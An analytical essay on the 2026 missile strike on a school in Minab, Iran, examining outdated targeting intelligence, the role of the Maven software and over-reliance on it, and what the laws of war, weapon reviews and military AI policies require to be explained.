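Saturday 28 February was a school day in Iran. After hearing that bombs had begun falling on Tehran at about 9:40, the staff decided to send the children home and called their parents. The first missile hit while many pupils were still waiting. A teacher who survived said this was at about 11:16 and that a second missile followed in less than a minute, according to the incident record by Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian casualties. Officials told Bloomberg that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and its grounds. A spokesman for Iran's education ministry counted three strikes, but the Associated Press could not verify the number.

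The reported death tolls differ too:

| Source | Dead | Children among them |
|---|---|---|
| Iranian state media, as cited by the Associated Press | 168 | Not given |
| Iranian state media, as cited by CNN | 182 | 168 |
| Minab county prosecutor, April 2026 | 156 | 120 |
| Amnesty International | 156 | 120 |
| Airwars, October 2026 | At least 157 | At least 123 |

The prosecutor gave 156 as a correction to the earlier total of 168, so the reports of 168 children and 14 adults probably used that total as the number of children. The prosecutor's figure consists of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a school bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars estimates between 157 and 168 victims. Its minimum is the best-documented figure because Airwars searched for independent evidence of each victim and identified all 157 by name.

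Shajareh Tayyebeh taught boys on the ground floor and girls upstairs, though news reports often call it a girls' school. According to the prosecutor, 73 of the dead pupils were boys and 47 were girls. Journalists seem to have repeated the "girls' school" description without checking it, much as American staff reused the building's classification.

### Explanations from March to September

The first dispute was over whose missile hit the school. President Trump suggested that Iran was responsible and claimed that it too had Tomahawks. Munitions experts told CNN that it does not (Cohen, Bordeaux and Mezzofiore, *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*). Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found US forces likely responsible (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In May the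 head of Centcom, Admiral Brad Cooper, said that preliminary findings had "correlated" the strike with US forces, which fell short of accepting responsibility, according to Zee News.

Many people blamed AI for the strike. The Pentagon was in a public dispute with Anthropic, and reporters had described the use of Claude in the capture of Venezuela's president. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth to ask how far the military had used AI in the Iran strikes.

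The New York Times (2026) reported on 11 March that officials thought new technology was an unlikely cause of the strike and suspected a human error common in war. On the same day, The Washington Post (2026) attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. A week later, former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told Albergotti that they blamed the people who gather intelligence and study satellite photographs. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake because it can process far more information than human-led systems. A web search could have found the school, and Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

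That argument is about what an AI system could have done if someone had given it the task. It doesn't show what the software in use did, or what its users believed it was doing.

In Bloomberg's September investigation, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry into the strike described a series of smaller failures: outdated intelligence, too little time, cuts in civilian-protection staff and too much reliance on AI. Some Centcom personnel had expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about potential targets, but the officials didn't know why those personnel had expected this.

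Palantir, which makes Maven, told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the data in the system or for finding flaws in the intelligence. It added that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. But they said users of such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract sets out.

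The March and September accounts conflict less than their headlines suggest. In March the officials mostly explained where the false information came from. They believed people had left an old record uncorrected, and nothing published since contradicts that. The September account also explains why nobody caught the error. Albergotti's conclusion that people, rather than AI, were to blame was therefore premature, as was the early suspicion that an algorithm had mistaken a school for a naval building.

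A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded on 17 September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching indiscriminate attacks, according to Hindustan Times. The finding, which is not binding, covered the Minab strike and a strike the same day on a sports complex and residential area in Lamerd. The mission said that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target at Minab and that this "went beyond negligence". A White House spokeswoman responded that Iran was the only party in the war to have committed war crimes.

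### A finished investigation that nobody has published

An officer from outside Centcom submitted a first version of the investigation report in April, and Centcom has held it since. A US official told Cohen that Centcom needed more time because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible mistakes. By comparison, after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in 2021, the Pentagon accepted responsibility and gave details in less than a month.

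In October, people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that Pentagon officials intended to withhold the report until at least after the 3 November midterm elections, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Drafts of the annual defence bill in both houses of Congress contained clauses to force its release. The Pentagon had published nothing by 26 November, when O'Connor (2026) reviewed the war in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, and there was no sign of a release in early December.

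The military also left out a step that normally follows a notable strike. Its standard assessment has three stages. The first two establish whether the missiles hit and damaged the intended target, and analysts finished them within a week. In the third, usually done by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), analysts examine all the relevant imagery and other intelligence. Three sources told Cohen that nobody had ordered this stage by early July. One thought it could have run alongside the separate investigation, and suspected that leaders wanted to avoid another embarrassment like the DIA's assessment of the 2025 strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, which had contradicted Trump. A US official said that the two could not run together and that the investigation was meant to replace the third stage.

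Sources also told Cohen that Centcom had given only a handful of officers access to the interviews with the people involved, although commanders still launching strikes could have used them to avoid the same mistake.

### The evidence behind each claim

The published claims rest on evidence of different kinds:

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| The school was visibly separate from the base | Commercial satellite images |
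| The missile was a Tomahawk | Fragments that weapons analysts examined |
| An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 | Unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg and the Associated Press |
| Commanders passed over alerts | Three unnamed sources who spoke to CNN |
| Staff expected Maven to flag old data | Unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg |
| No civilian-harm team reviewed the site | Unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg |
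| Palantir's new features have caught errors | One unnamed person who spoke to Bloomberg |

Many other outlets have repeated these claims without adding evidence. Hindustan Times, Zee News and The Decoder summarise Bloomberg, and Bloomberg and the Associated Press may even have relied on the same officials. Similarly, several reports on one building may all go back to the same database entry.

The claim about over-reliance on AI has the weakest support relative to its importance. It comes from officials who have worked on the investigation and are well placed to know, but they haven't said how many staff relied too heavily on Maven or whether any of those staff handled the Minab target. They also said they could share only limited information. Outsiders can't tell whether over-reliance is a main finding of the unpublished report or just one of many.

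### What the tools could have shown

Nothing published shows that an image-recognition model classified the school. Albergotti writes that the military's AI mostly helps identify unknown or moving targets, while a base like this one would have come from a list that Centcom has built over decades. If no model classified the building, there was no score for a heat map to explain. If someone had made a heat map from the 2018 image anyway, it might have highlighted the painted walls or the pitch, but the user would have learned more from looking at the photograph.

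Maven did recommend the site for the first day. Shapley values might have shown that this recommendation depended mainly on the site's classification as an IRGC facility. That explanation would have been correct, and it would have looked convincing because the Guard's naval division was high on Centcom's list of priorities. But as in the earlier example of an outdated label, the values would not have shown that the record was old.

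A language model asked to justify the target would presumably have given the same reason. It could have given a better answer only if someone had given it the 2019 note, the dates or the business listings. It is not known whether Claude processed anything about this site.

A counterfactual explanation would have been more useful, because it would have directed a reviewer to the classification. After the strike, however, investigators can name many changes that might have prevented it:

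| Change | Would it have prevented the strike? |
|---|---|
| Someone updates the record to "school" | Almost certainly, since military experts say the site would have come off the list |
| The 2019 note reaches the target database | Probably, if someone reads it |
| Commanders act on the alert | Probably, if the new check includes a recent image |
| Civilian-harm specialists review the site | Uncertain, according to the investigators |
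| Maven flags a conflict in the data | Only if it can access the conflicting information and someone responds |

Several of these explanations can be true at once, so giving only some of them can mislead, as Martens and colleagues warned about loan decisions. A fair account would include them all. Palantir has reason to stress the first, a critic of Palantir the last, and Hegseth's opponents the fourth, which has weaker support than the first three.

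Provenance could have exposed the error directly by showing when somebody last confirmed the record. The value of a database entry as evidence depends on how reliably people correct it when a building changes use:

ratio = P(listed as naval if still naval) / P(listed as naval if now a school)

Suppose buildings in naval use are always listed as naval. If officials correct 90% of the entries for converted buildings, a building in naval use is 10 times as likely to be listed as naval as a converted one (1/0.1), so the entry is good evidence. If they correct only 10%, it is about 1.1 times as likely (1/0.9), and the entry hardly helps to tell the two apart. Most naval buildings never become schools, so even a badly kept list is usually right. But if 1% of 1,000 first-day targets had changed use, a planner who trusted the list would have approved ten wrong targets.

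A comparison with current imagery doesn't depend on the database. The fence and the new entrance would have shown that something had changed, though a navy might also fence off part of its own base. The play markings and painted walls would have suggested that the building had become a school. Software can make such comparisons for every target on a list without waiting for a reviewer to become suspicious.

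The Decoder reports that some targeting experts also want targets checked automatically against public services such as Google Maps. Public maps contain mistakes, and an enemy could list a barracks as a school, so a mismatch should send the target to a person for review, not remove it automatically. At Minab, a reviewer would have needed only minutes to find several independent signs of a school.

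### Warnings that commanders passed over

If CNN's sources are right, commanders received alerts that the intelligence was years old and had to be checked again, so a lack of explanation wasn't the main problem. One source called the information "obviously old" and said officials knew within days how the mistake had happened, according to Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'*. But Trump said in July that he didn't think anybody would ever be able to say what had happened.

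Commanders may have ignored the alerts partly because there were so many. In an invented example, 600 of 1,000 targets carry an alert about old information, and ten of those 600 have become civilian sites. Each alert has a 1.7% chance of marking a civilian site, so a commander will almost certainly be right to override any single alert but will approve strikes on ten civilian sites by overriding them all. Spending ten minutes looking at a recent image of each flagged site would take 100 hours, or five hours each for 20 people. This check might delay a first wave of strikes by part of a day, but it could be done, especially in a campaign planned over months.

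A more specific warning might have been harder to override. "Needs re-verification" could apply to hundreds of records, whereas "play markings visible in 2018 image" applies to very few and suggests why the target may be wrong. The analyst's 2019 note may have contained a similar detail. That is a reason to connect the databases and make warnings more informative, but nobody knows whether commanders in such a hurry would have read the longer text. Requiring a named person to look at a recent image before any strike on a flagged site would depend less on the commanders' attention.

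It is also unclear who saw the alerts. CNN places them in the target-development software and its databases, but no published account mentions whether they also appeared in Maven. If they did not, the commanders would have ignored a warning that Maven users further along the chain never saw. A user who expected Maven to flag old data might then have assumed that the target had passed a check. Only the logs and the interviews could establish whether this happened.

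Explainability tools offer little help with a missing warning, because they explain outputs and here the software produced none. An empty space on the screen can mean "record checked, no conflict found" or "record not checked", so a display could instead show which one applies.

### Palantir's new features

After the strike, Palantir added features to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target. They search for facts that would rule the target out, and flag inconsistencies and inaccuracies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the features had already caught some anomalies.

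This is close to what some Centcom staff wrongly believed Maven already did. It is a sensible fix, but the number of anomalies it has caught means little without the numbers of misses and false alarms. It would have missed the Minab error if it compared only the records inside Maven and all of them went back to the same old classification. To find the inconsistency, it would have needed the note in the unlinked tool, a recent image or a public source.

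The features could also increase the reliance that investigators criticised. Users now have good reason to expect a warning, so they may check even less when none appears. Centcom could measure this by putting outdated records into exercises and counting how many the software fails to flag, and how many of those its users also miss.

### Human error and AI error

In one sense the error was human. People let the record go out of date, put a note where targeting staff couldn't find it, ordered the rush and approved the strike. In Santoro's terms, this was more a failure of information than of the system, since a large staff working from paper files could easily have chosen the same building from the same record.

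But the phrase "human error" leaves out how the software shaped what people did. When staff miss old data because they expect a program to find it, they make an error of omission that they couldn't make without the program. The designers' choices about what to display, the training and the contract all influence whether users make this error. Maven also cut hours of work to minutes, and somebody might have noticed the school in those hours. Nobody can say how likely that was, since staff had also reviewed the building before the war without correcting the record.

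"AI error" is misleading in a different way. It suggests that a model misread the site, which no published evidence supports, and it would lead people to try to fix the model. A more accurate classifier or a more faithful explanation of its scores would not have fixed the record, the unlinked note or the bypassed alerts. Retraining analysts would not have corrected the staff's false idea of what Maven checked.

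Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, thinks it matters less whether a person or a machine decides than whether anyone checks the result afterwards. In his experience, civilian deaths often result from unchallenged assumptions, and an AI system that copies existing procedures can repeat such errors faster. Lewis told O'Connor that armed forces rarely ask suppliers for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. Palantir was able to build a check on the underlying intelligence within months of the strike, which suggests that the earlier obstacle was not mainly technical.

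## What do the laws of war and military policy require to be explained?

The laws of war require people to make certain judgements before an attack and to deal with violations afterwards. They don't mention explainability, and no treaty prohibits a weapon merely because nobody can interpret its software. An unexplained output interferes with some of the duties the law does impose more than with others. A commander doesn't need to know why the software labelled an object a launcher if a clear photograph shows one, but has very little to judge if the label is the only evidence.

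Most of the relevant rules are in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 and Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that protects civilians from attack. The United States hasn't ratified the Protocol, but many of its rules bind all states as customary law, which consists of practices that states accept as legally binding. The obligations fall on people, not weapons, as Salmanowitz notes in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2018), citing the Pentagon's Law of War Manual. A commander therefore can't justify a strike just by saying that a machine recommended it.

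### Judgements before an attack

Under the rule of distinction, commanders may attack combatants and military objectives, but civilians only while they take a direct part in the fighting. Commanders must be able to show that they reasonably regarded the target as lawful, given the information they had. If they are unsure whether a school is serving a military purpose, Article 52 of Additional Protocol I requires them to presume that it isn't.

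A label without an explanation can support a reasonable belief if the commander knows how often such labels are right in similar conditions. But in the earlier example, only about 9% of the detector's flags were right when launchers were rare, and no reasonable commander would bomb a truck because of one flag. No treaty sets the percentage of flags that must be right before a commander can rely on one.

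Proportionality prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage that the commander anticipates. The commander must be able to state the expected harm and advantage, and explain why the advantage justifies the harm. Suppose software estimates that a strike on a block of flats will kill three civilians. That may be right at midday, when most of the 40 residents are at work, but far too low at night. The commander needs to know what time of day the estimate assumes, but not how the network calculated it. A single score that combined harm and advantage would be worse, because the commander couldn't see how the software had weighed one against the other.

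The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, and to choose weapons and methods that spare civilians as far as possible. They must be able to show what they checked and why further checks weren't practicable. Staff can still look at a recent photograph when a system doesn't explain its output, but if they don't know that a recommendation depends on an old database entry, they may not realise that the entry needs checking. The UN mission's finding on Minab also concerned a failure to verify the target.

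What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including military ones, so a commander under fire can do less than one who has months to plan. Human Rights Watch, in *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), argues that armed forces can't use this to excuse a shortage of time they created themselves, such as by choosing software that produces targets faster than their staff can verify them. This seems right for a planned campaign but is less clear for air defence, where the speed of the enemy's missile limits the time available.

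### Sullivan's argument

In a Lieber Institute article, Sullivan argues that all three rules presuppose reasons that a commander can assess, since the legality of an attack often depends on the attacker's explanation for it. One example is deciding whether a civilian is taking a direct part in hostilities. International law does not define this, according to a US Navy handbook, which calls for an "honest determination" based on all the relevant facts available at the time. A man digging beside a road at night may be planting a bomb or repairing a pipe. If software labels him a fighter without showing which facts it used, the commander can't weigh those facts.

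Sullivan sees a greater difficulty with proportionality, because the value of a target changes with the course of the war. Destroying a bridge may matter a great deal before the enemy has crossed it and hardly at all afterward. Germany holds that "no abstract calculations" of military advantage are possible, and Canada expects commanders to have an "honest and reasonable expectation" of what an attack will contribute. If a model has already made the proportionality assessment, the commander may have lost control of the decision without noticing. On precautions, Sullivan doubts that anyone can verify a target without knowing what information led to its selection.

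The argument is convincing when applied to the information behind a recommendation, such as the source and age of each record, but weaker when applied to the model's internal workings. Commanders have always relied on intelligence officers whose reasoning they can't inspect directly, and the law has never forbidden this. But they can ask an officer how old a photograph is and what else a building might be. A system that can't provide those answers gives them less to work with than a competent officer would.

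In 2018 Salmanowitz hoped that explainable AI would fill this gap. An autonomous weapon might not fire unless its explanation met certain criteria, such as showing that it had taken nearby civilians into account. Later research makes this look risky because explanations can be unfaithful. A weapon that misidentified a bus as a launcher could produce an explanation that fits the mistake and passes the test.

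### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of the Protocol requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether the law would prohibit its use. Among other things, the state must show that the weapon isn't indiscriminate, meaning that users can direct it at a particular military objective and limit its effects. The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia regarded the M-87 Orkan rocket as indiscriminate because nobody could aim it at specific targets in Zagreb.

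*Algorithmic fog of war* (Kwik and Van Engers, 2021) examines how opaque models affect such duties before, during and after a weapon's use. During the review, testers can measure how often a model is wrong, but if they don't know why, they can't rule out that it will behave differently elsewhere. Kwik and Van Engers adopt the view that a weapon isn't adequately controllable if there is more than a remote possibility that it will act unforeseeably. A weapon's behavior is harder to foresee if its model keeps learning in the field, or if designers add randomness to stop an enemy from exploiting a pattern.

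Explanations can be most useful during a weapon's review, because engineers still have time to correct the problems they find. Reviewers can also approve a weapon with conditions. If attribution maps suggest that a detector relies on the sand around a launcher, reviewers could restrict the detector to deserts until engineers have retrained and retested it. Commanders can follow such a restriction without understanding the model.

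It is unclear whether Article 36 covers software that recommends targets but doesn't fire at them. Kwik and Van Engers focus on weapons and leave such software out. In *Combat Code Compliance* (2024), a doctoral thesis on the development of targeting AI, Afina addresses the question and calls for repeated reviews as a system changes. For example, a review of Maven when it used Claude would not have established how the system behaves with the models that replaced Claude.

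Lawyers disagree about whether states outside the Protocol must hold a formal review. Indiscriminate weapons are still unlawful for those states.

### Is tested performance enough?

Soldiers fire guided missiles without knowing how the guidance software works, and this is not generally considered unlawful. Wood similarly argues that users of AI mainly need to know when a system will work. Marijan (2025), in *Through a Glass, Darkly*, quotes an Israeli colonel who is sometimes "satisfied with traceability, not explainability". The colonel wants to understand and monitor the critical parts of the process, not every artificial neuron.

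Kwik and Van Engers largely agree about the moment of attack. Nobody can audit or rewrite a network on the battlefield, so they think it neither reasonable nor efficient to insist on interpretation there. The commander needs a sound idea of how the weapon will behave in the conditions at hand, and that has to come from earlier tests. They also accept that the law doesn't require perfect accuracy, which no weapon has ever had, and that a single malfunction doesn't make a type of weapon unlawful. The law doesn't punish reasonable mistakes made in good faith either.

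There is also a humanitarian argument for allowing opaque systems, because requiring an interpretable detector could kill more civilians if an opaque one makes fewer mistakes. Kwik and Van Engers leave open how to balance interpretability against performance, but they reject a weapon that sacrifices all interpretability for performance.

The comparison with missiles has its limits. Gunners can measure on a range how far their shells scatter, and the scatter is much the same whether the shells land near a tank or a bus. A recognition model's error rate depends on what is in the picture, so testers have to cover many conditions, and that takes a lot of data. If a model makes no errors in n tests, the testers can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000 only if

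(1 − 0.001)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which requires about 3,000 tests. Five kinds of terrain, four kinds of light and three kinds of weather make 60 combinations, and testing each of them to this standard would take about 180,000 pictures with known contents. An armed force might manage that for common vehicles, but not for every disguise an enemy could invent.

Explanations can make the testing more efficient. Once developers know that a model responds to long flat roofs, they can test it on hundreds of flat-roofed buses instead of relying on a random sample to include some. Marijan also reports a proposal to recertify any system before an armed force uses it in conditions it wasn't tested in, such as a reconnaissance program that worked well in Ukraine and will now be used in a desert.

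### Investigating suspected violations

The laws of war require states to suppress violations, which includes investigating them, disciplining those responsible and changing instructions to prevent a recurrence. States must also prosecute the most serious violations, known as grave breaches. After a violation, a state must be able to show what happened and what it has done to prevent another.

An opaque model hinders both, according to Kwik and Van Engers. Without knowing the cause, nobody can be sure that a repair works, or whether other weapons with the same software have the same fault. But the duty still applies when the cause is unknown. Users who can't correct a fault must withdraw the weapon, so a state that can't find out why a drone attacked a bus can still ground every drone that runs the same model. Good logs and a successful replay would let it ground fewer drones.

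Marijan points out that even if predictability is enough for users, investigators need some explanation to tell whether the system malfunctioned or a person made the fatal decision. Survivors also have an interest in such explanations. Human Rights Watch argues that states can't meet their duty to provide remedies for violations unless they are open about how their systems work and how they use them.

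### Criminal responsibility for an unexplained error

If an operator approves a strike on the bus because they honestly believe the software's label of "missile launcher", the strike is normally not a war crime. War crimes generally require intent or knowledge. Under Article 30 of the International Criminal Court's statute, knowing of a consequence means being aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". Lawyers also recognise a less demanding standard, dolus eventualis, which covers people who are aware of a risk and accept it.

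An unexplained error may meet neither standard, because the operator can plausibly say that nobody could have foreseen it. Kwik and Van Engers illustrate the problem with an American fraud case, in which a trader named Coscia used an algorithm to manipulate the market with false orders. The court found that he had the necessary intent, relying heavily on testimony that he had asked for a program that did this. If he had only told a learning algorithm to maximise profit, and it had learned to place false orders by itself, prosecutors would have had much less evidence of his intent, so opacity could protect people who prefer not to know how their systems work.

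Unexplained errors also make legal causation hard to establish. If wind blows a missile into a block of flats beside a military radio station, the law still treats the person who launched it as the cause, provided a reasonable person could have foreseen the result. When nobody knows why the software misidentified the bus, it is hard to say what anyone could have foreseen. The enemy may even have contributed to the error by accident, for instance if camouflage meant to hide a launcher confused the model.

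The timing of an explanation matters a good deal for criminal responsibility. If an engineer proves months after the strike that the bus's roof raised the score, that explains the output but not the operator's state of mind. A test report from before the strike, showing that the model mistakes flat-roofed buses for launchers at dusk, would be much better evidence of what the operator knew, provided the operator had read it.

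The standards are also hard to apply to large numbers of strikes. A commander who approves 1,000 strikes recommended by a system that is wrong 5% of the time can expect about 50 errors, but doesn't know which strikes they will be. Nobody can say whether judges would count that as knowledge, because no court had yet tried a war crime committed with an AI-enabled targeting system when Bo (2025) reviewed the question in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*. The state can be responsible for breaking the laws of war even if no individual has committed a crime.

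### Bo's case against separating human and machine error

Bo is replying to the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller, who argues that such gaps in responsibility are not new. A soldier who launches a normally reliable cruise missile commits no crime if it malfunctions and kills civilians, and neither does one who attacks a vehicle that they genuinely but wrongly believe is a tank. Heller expects autonomous weapons to make fewer mistakes of this kind than soldiers do. On this view, the gap should worry us only if AI widens it.

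Bo objects that one can't neatly divide errors into human and machine ones. Most armed forces intend to combine people with AI, and each influences the other. Workers label the training pictures, programmers set the categories, and somebody decides which behaviour marks a fighter. If that person treats frequent changes of phone number as suspicious, the assumption later affects the machine's recommendation, which in turn influences an officer who has 20 seconds to review it. Bo uses the term "forced errors" for cases where a person makes the final mistake but earlier faults in the system made it inevitable.

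For similar reasons, Bo doubts that anyone can show that machines are more accurate than humans. No good statistics exist on human targeting errors, and states haven't agreed how many errors a weapon may make. Obeying the law also requires judging context, not only recognising objects correctly.

The Minab strike supports Bo's main point, since neither "human error" nor "machine error" describes it well. But the argument about statistics is a problem for both sides, because if nobody can compare the error rates, critics can't show that AI has made targeting less accurate either.

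Bo fears that courts will blame whoever was nearest to the controls. Studies of some aviation accidents found that pilots took the blame even as automated systems did more of the flying. Bo expects war crimes law to focus more on people who fail to supervise a system, and on awareness of risk instead of direct intent. Programmers and the officials who conduct legal reviews might also face charges.

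Heller's position seems closer to current law, under which an honest mistake isn't a crime. Lowering the standard might reach commanders who ignored a known weakness, but it might equally reach junior operators who had neither the time nor the information to do better, which Bo wants to avoid.

### Official policies on explanation

Governments have also adopted policies on military AI. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) quotes the US directive on autonomy in weapon systems, and a fact sheet, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), summarises a more recent presidential memorandum. The wording differs a good deal:

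| Policy | Requirement |
|---|---|
| NATO's first AI strategy, 2021 | "Explainability and Traceability": AI must "be appropriately understandable and transparent" |
| US directive on autonomy in weapon systems, 2023 | Commanders and operators can "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" |
| Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI, 2023 | Methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation are "transparent to and auditable by their relevant defense personnel" |
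| US presidential memorandum, June 2026 | Systems are "robust, steerable, controllable", with clear lines of accountability |

Only the NATO text in this table mentions explainability, and the word "appropriately" lets members decide how much explainability they need. Sullivan notes that NATO's revised 2024 strategy repeated the principle without setting any goals for it. The clause from the US directive concerns human judgement, but doesn't specify what a person must understand to exercise it.

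The United States led the Political Declaration, a non-binding text that 54 states had endorsed by January 2025, according to Marijan. The declaration doesn't mention explainability. Sullivan objects that it covers only what goes into a model, not the model itself. Developers could document all four million training pictures and still not know why the model gave the bus a score of 0.84.

The objection is fair, but records are easier to demand than explanations, and an auditor can check whether the records exist. A more practical weakness is that the measure, which covers how armed forces develop AI, doesn't clearly extend to the data a system receives in use, such as an outdated database entry. It also promises transparency only to defence personnel, not to a family that lost a child in a strike.

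Sullivan suggests two reasons for the retreat from explainability. Generative AI such as ChatGPT encouraged developers to build first and explain later, and many people believe that improving performance makes AI less explainable. Rudin disputes this belief.

### American policy in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), issued in June, calls on the armed forces to adopt AI faster. It also gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive on autonomous weapons and requires a review every year. The deadline fell in September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it.

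In April the Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine without announcing it. The document describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. People would no longer be in the loop, starting each action, and could only supervise. The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and the need for clear ethical guidelines, but doesn't provide those guidelines. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. This doesn't necessarily contradict the doctrine, since the official described current practice and the new chapter is about the future.

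That future may be close. Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command in the autumn, and *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reported on 2 December that an internal memo had set deadlines for establishing it.

The Pentagon has adopted a stricter rule for computer code. An instruction that took effect on 8 September requires teams that write software with AI to record the models, versions and significant datasets they use, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The record is meant to let others trace what the AI contributed. The instruction doesn't cover targeting, but a similar record for every targeting recommendation would give investigators part of what they need.

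### UN talks and the campaign for a moratorium

States have discussed autonomous weapons at the UN in Geneva for more than a decade, under a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an expert group's draft as of December 2025, defines autonomous weapons as systems that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without human intervention. Maven recommends targets to people, so it falls outside this definition.

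The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. On 21 November the treaty's 128 members agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument, but left open whether it will be binding. Nearly 100 states wanted binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026). Decisions require consensus, so any of the three could have blocked a stronger mandate.

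The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted the outcome. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that the ICRC wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people. Since 2021 it has counted a weapon as unpredictable if users can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain its effects, which is less demanding than requiring them to explain each output.

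In an August working paper, the ICRC (2026) also proposed restricting autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. This would allow attacks on tanks but not on schools, which become targets only if soldiers are using them. The weapon would not have to make some of the judgements that are hardest to explain, but it could still mistake a bus for a launcher.

Human Rights Watch supports a treaty on autonomous weapons, but the treaty talks leave out decision-support systems. In June 2026 it addressed these systems, calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium would last until states have put several safeguards in place, including meaningful human control and a requirement that all systems be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable.

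Human Rights Watch understands opacity broadly. Users may be unable to question an output because the model gives no readable reasons, because they don't know what data went in, because several components interacted, because a company or the military keeps the details secret, or because nobody gave them training, documents or time. Attribution maps and similar tools mainly address the lack of readable reasons. The other problems require changes to contracts, staffing and record-keeping.

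The proposal covers the systems that armed forces now use most, but two of its terms need defining. It is unclear whether a commander who checks a yellow box against a fresh photograph has used AI as the "basis" for the decision. Human Rights Watch also doesn't specify how explainable a system must be, so a state could show a heat map beside every target and claim to have met the condition.
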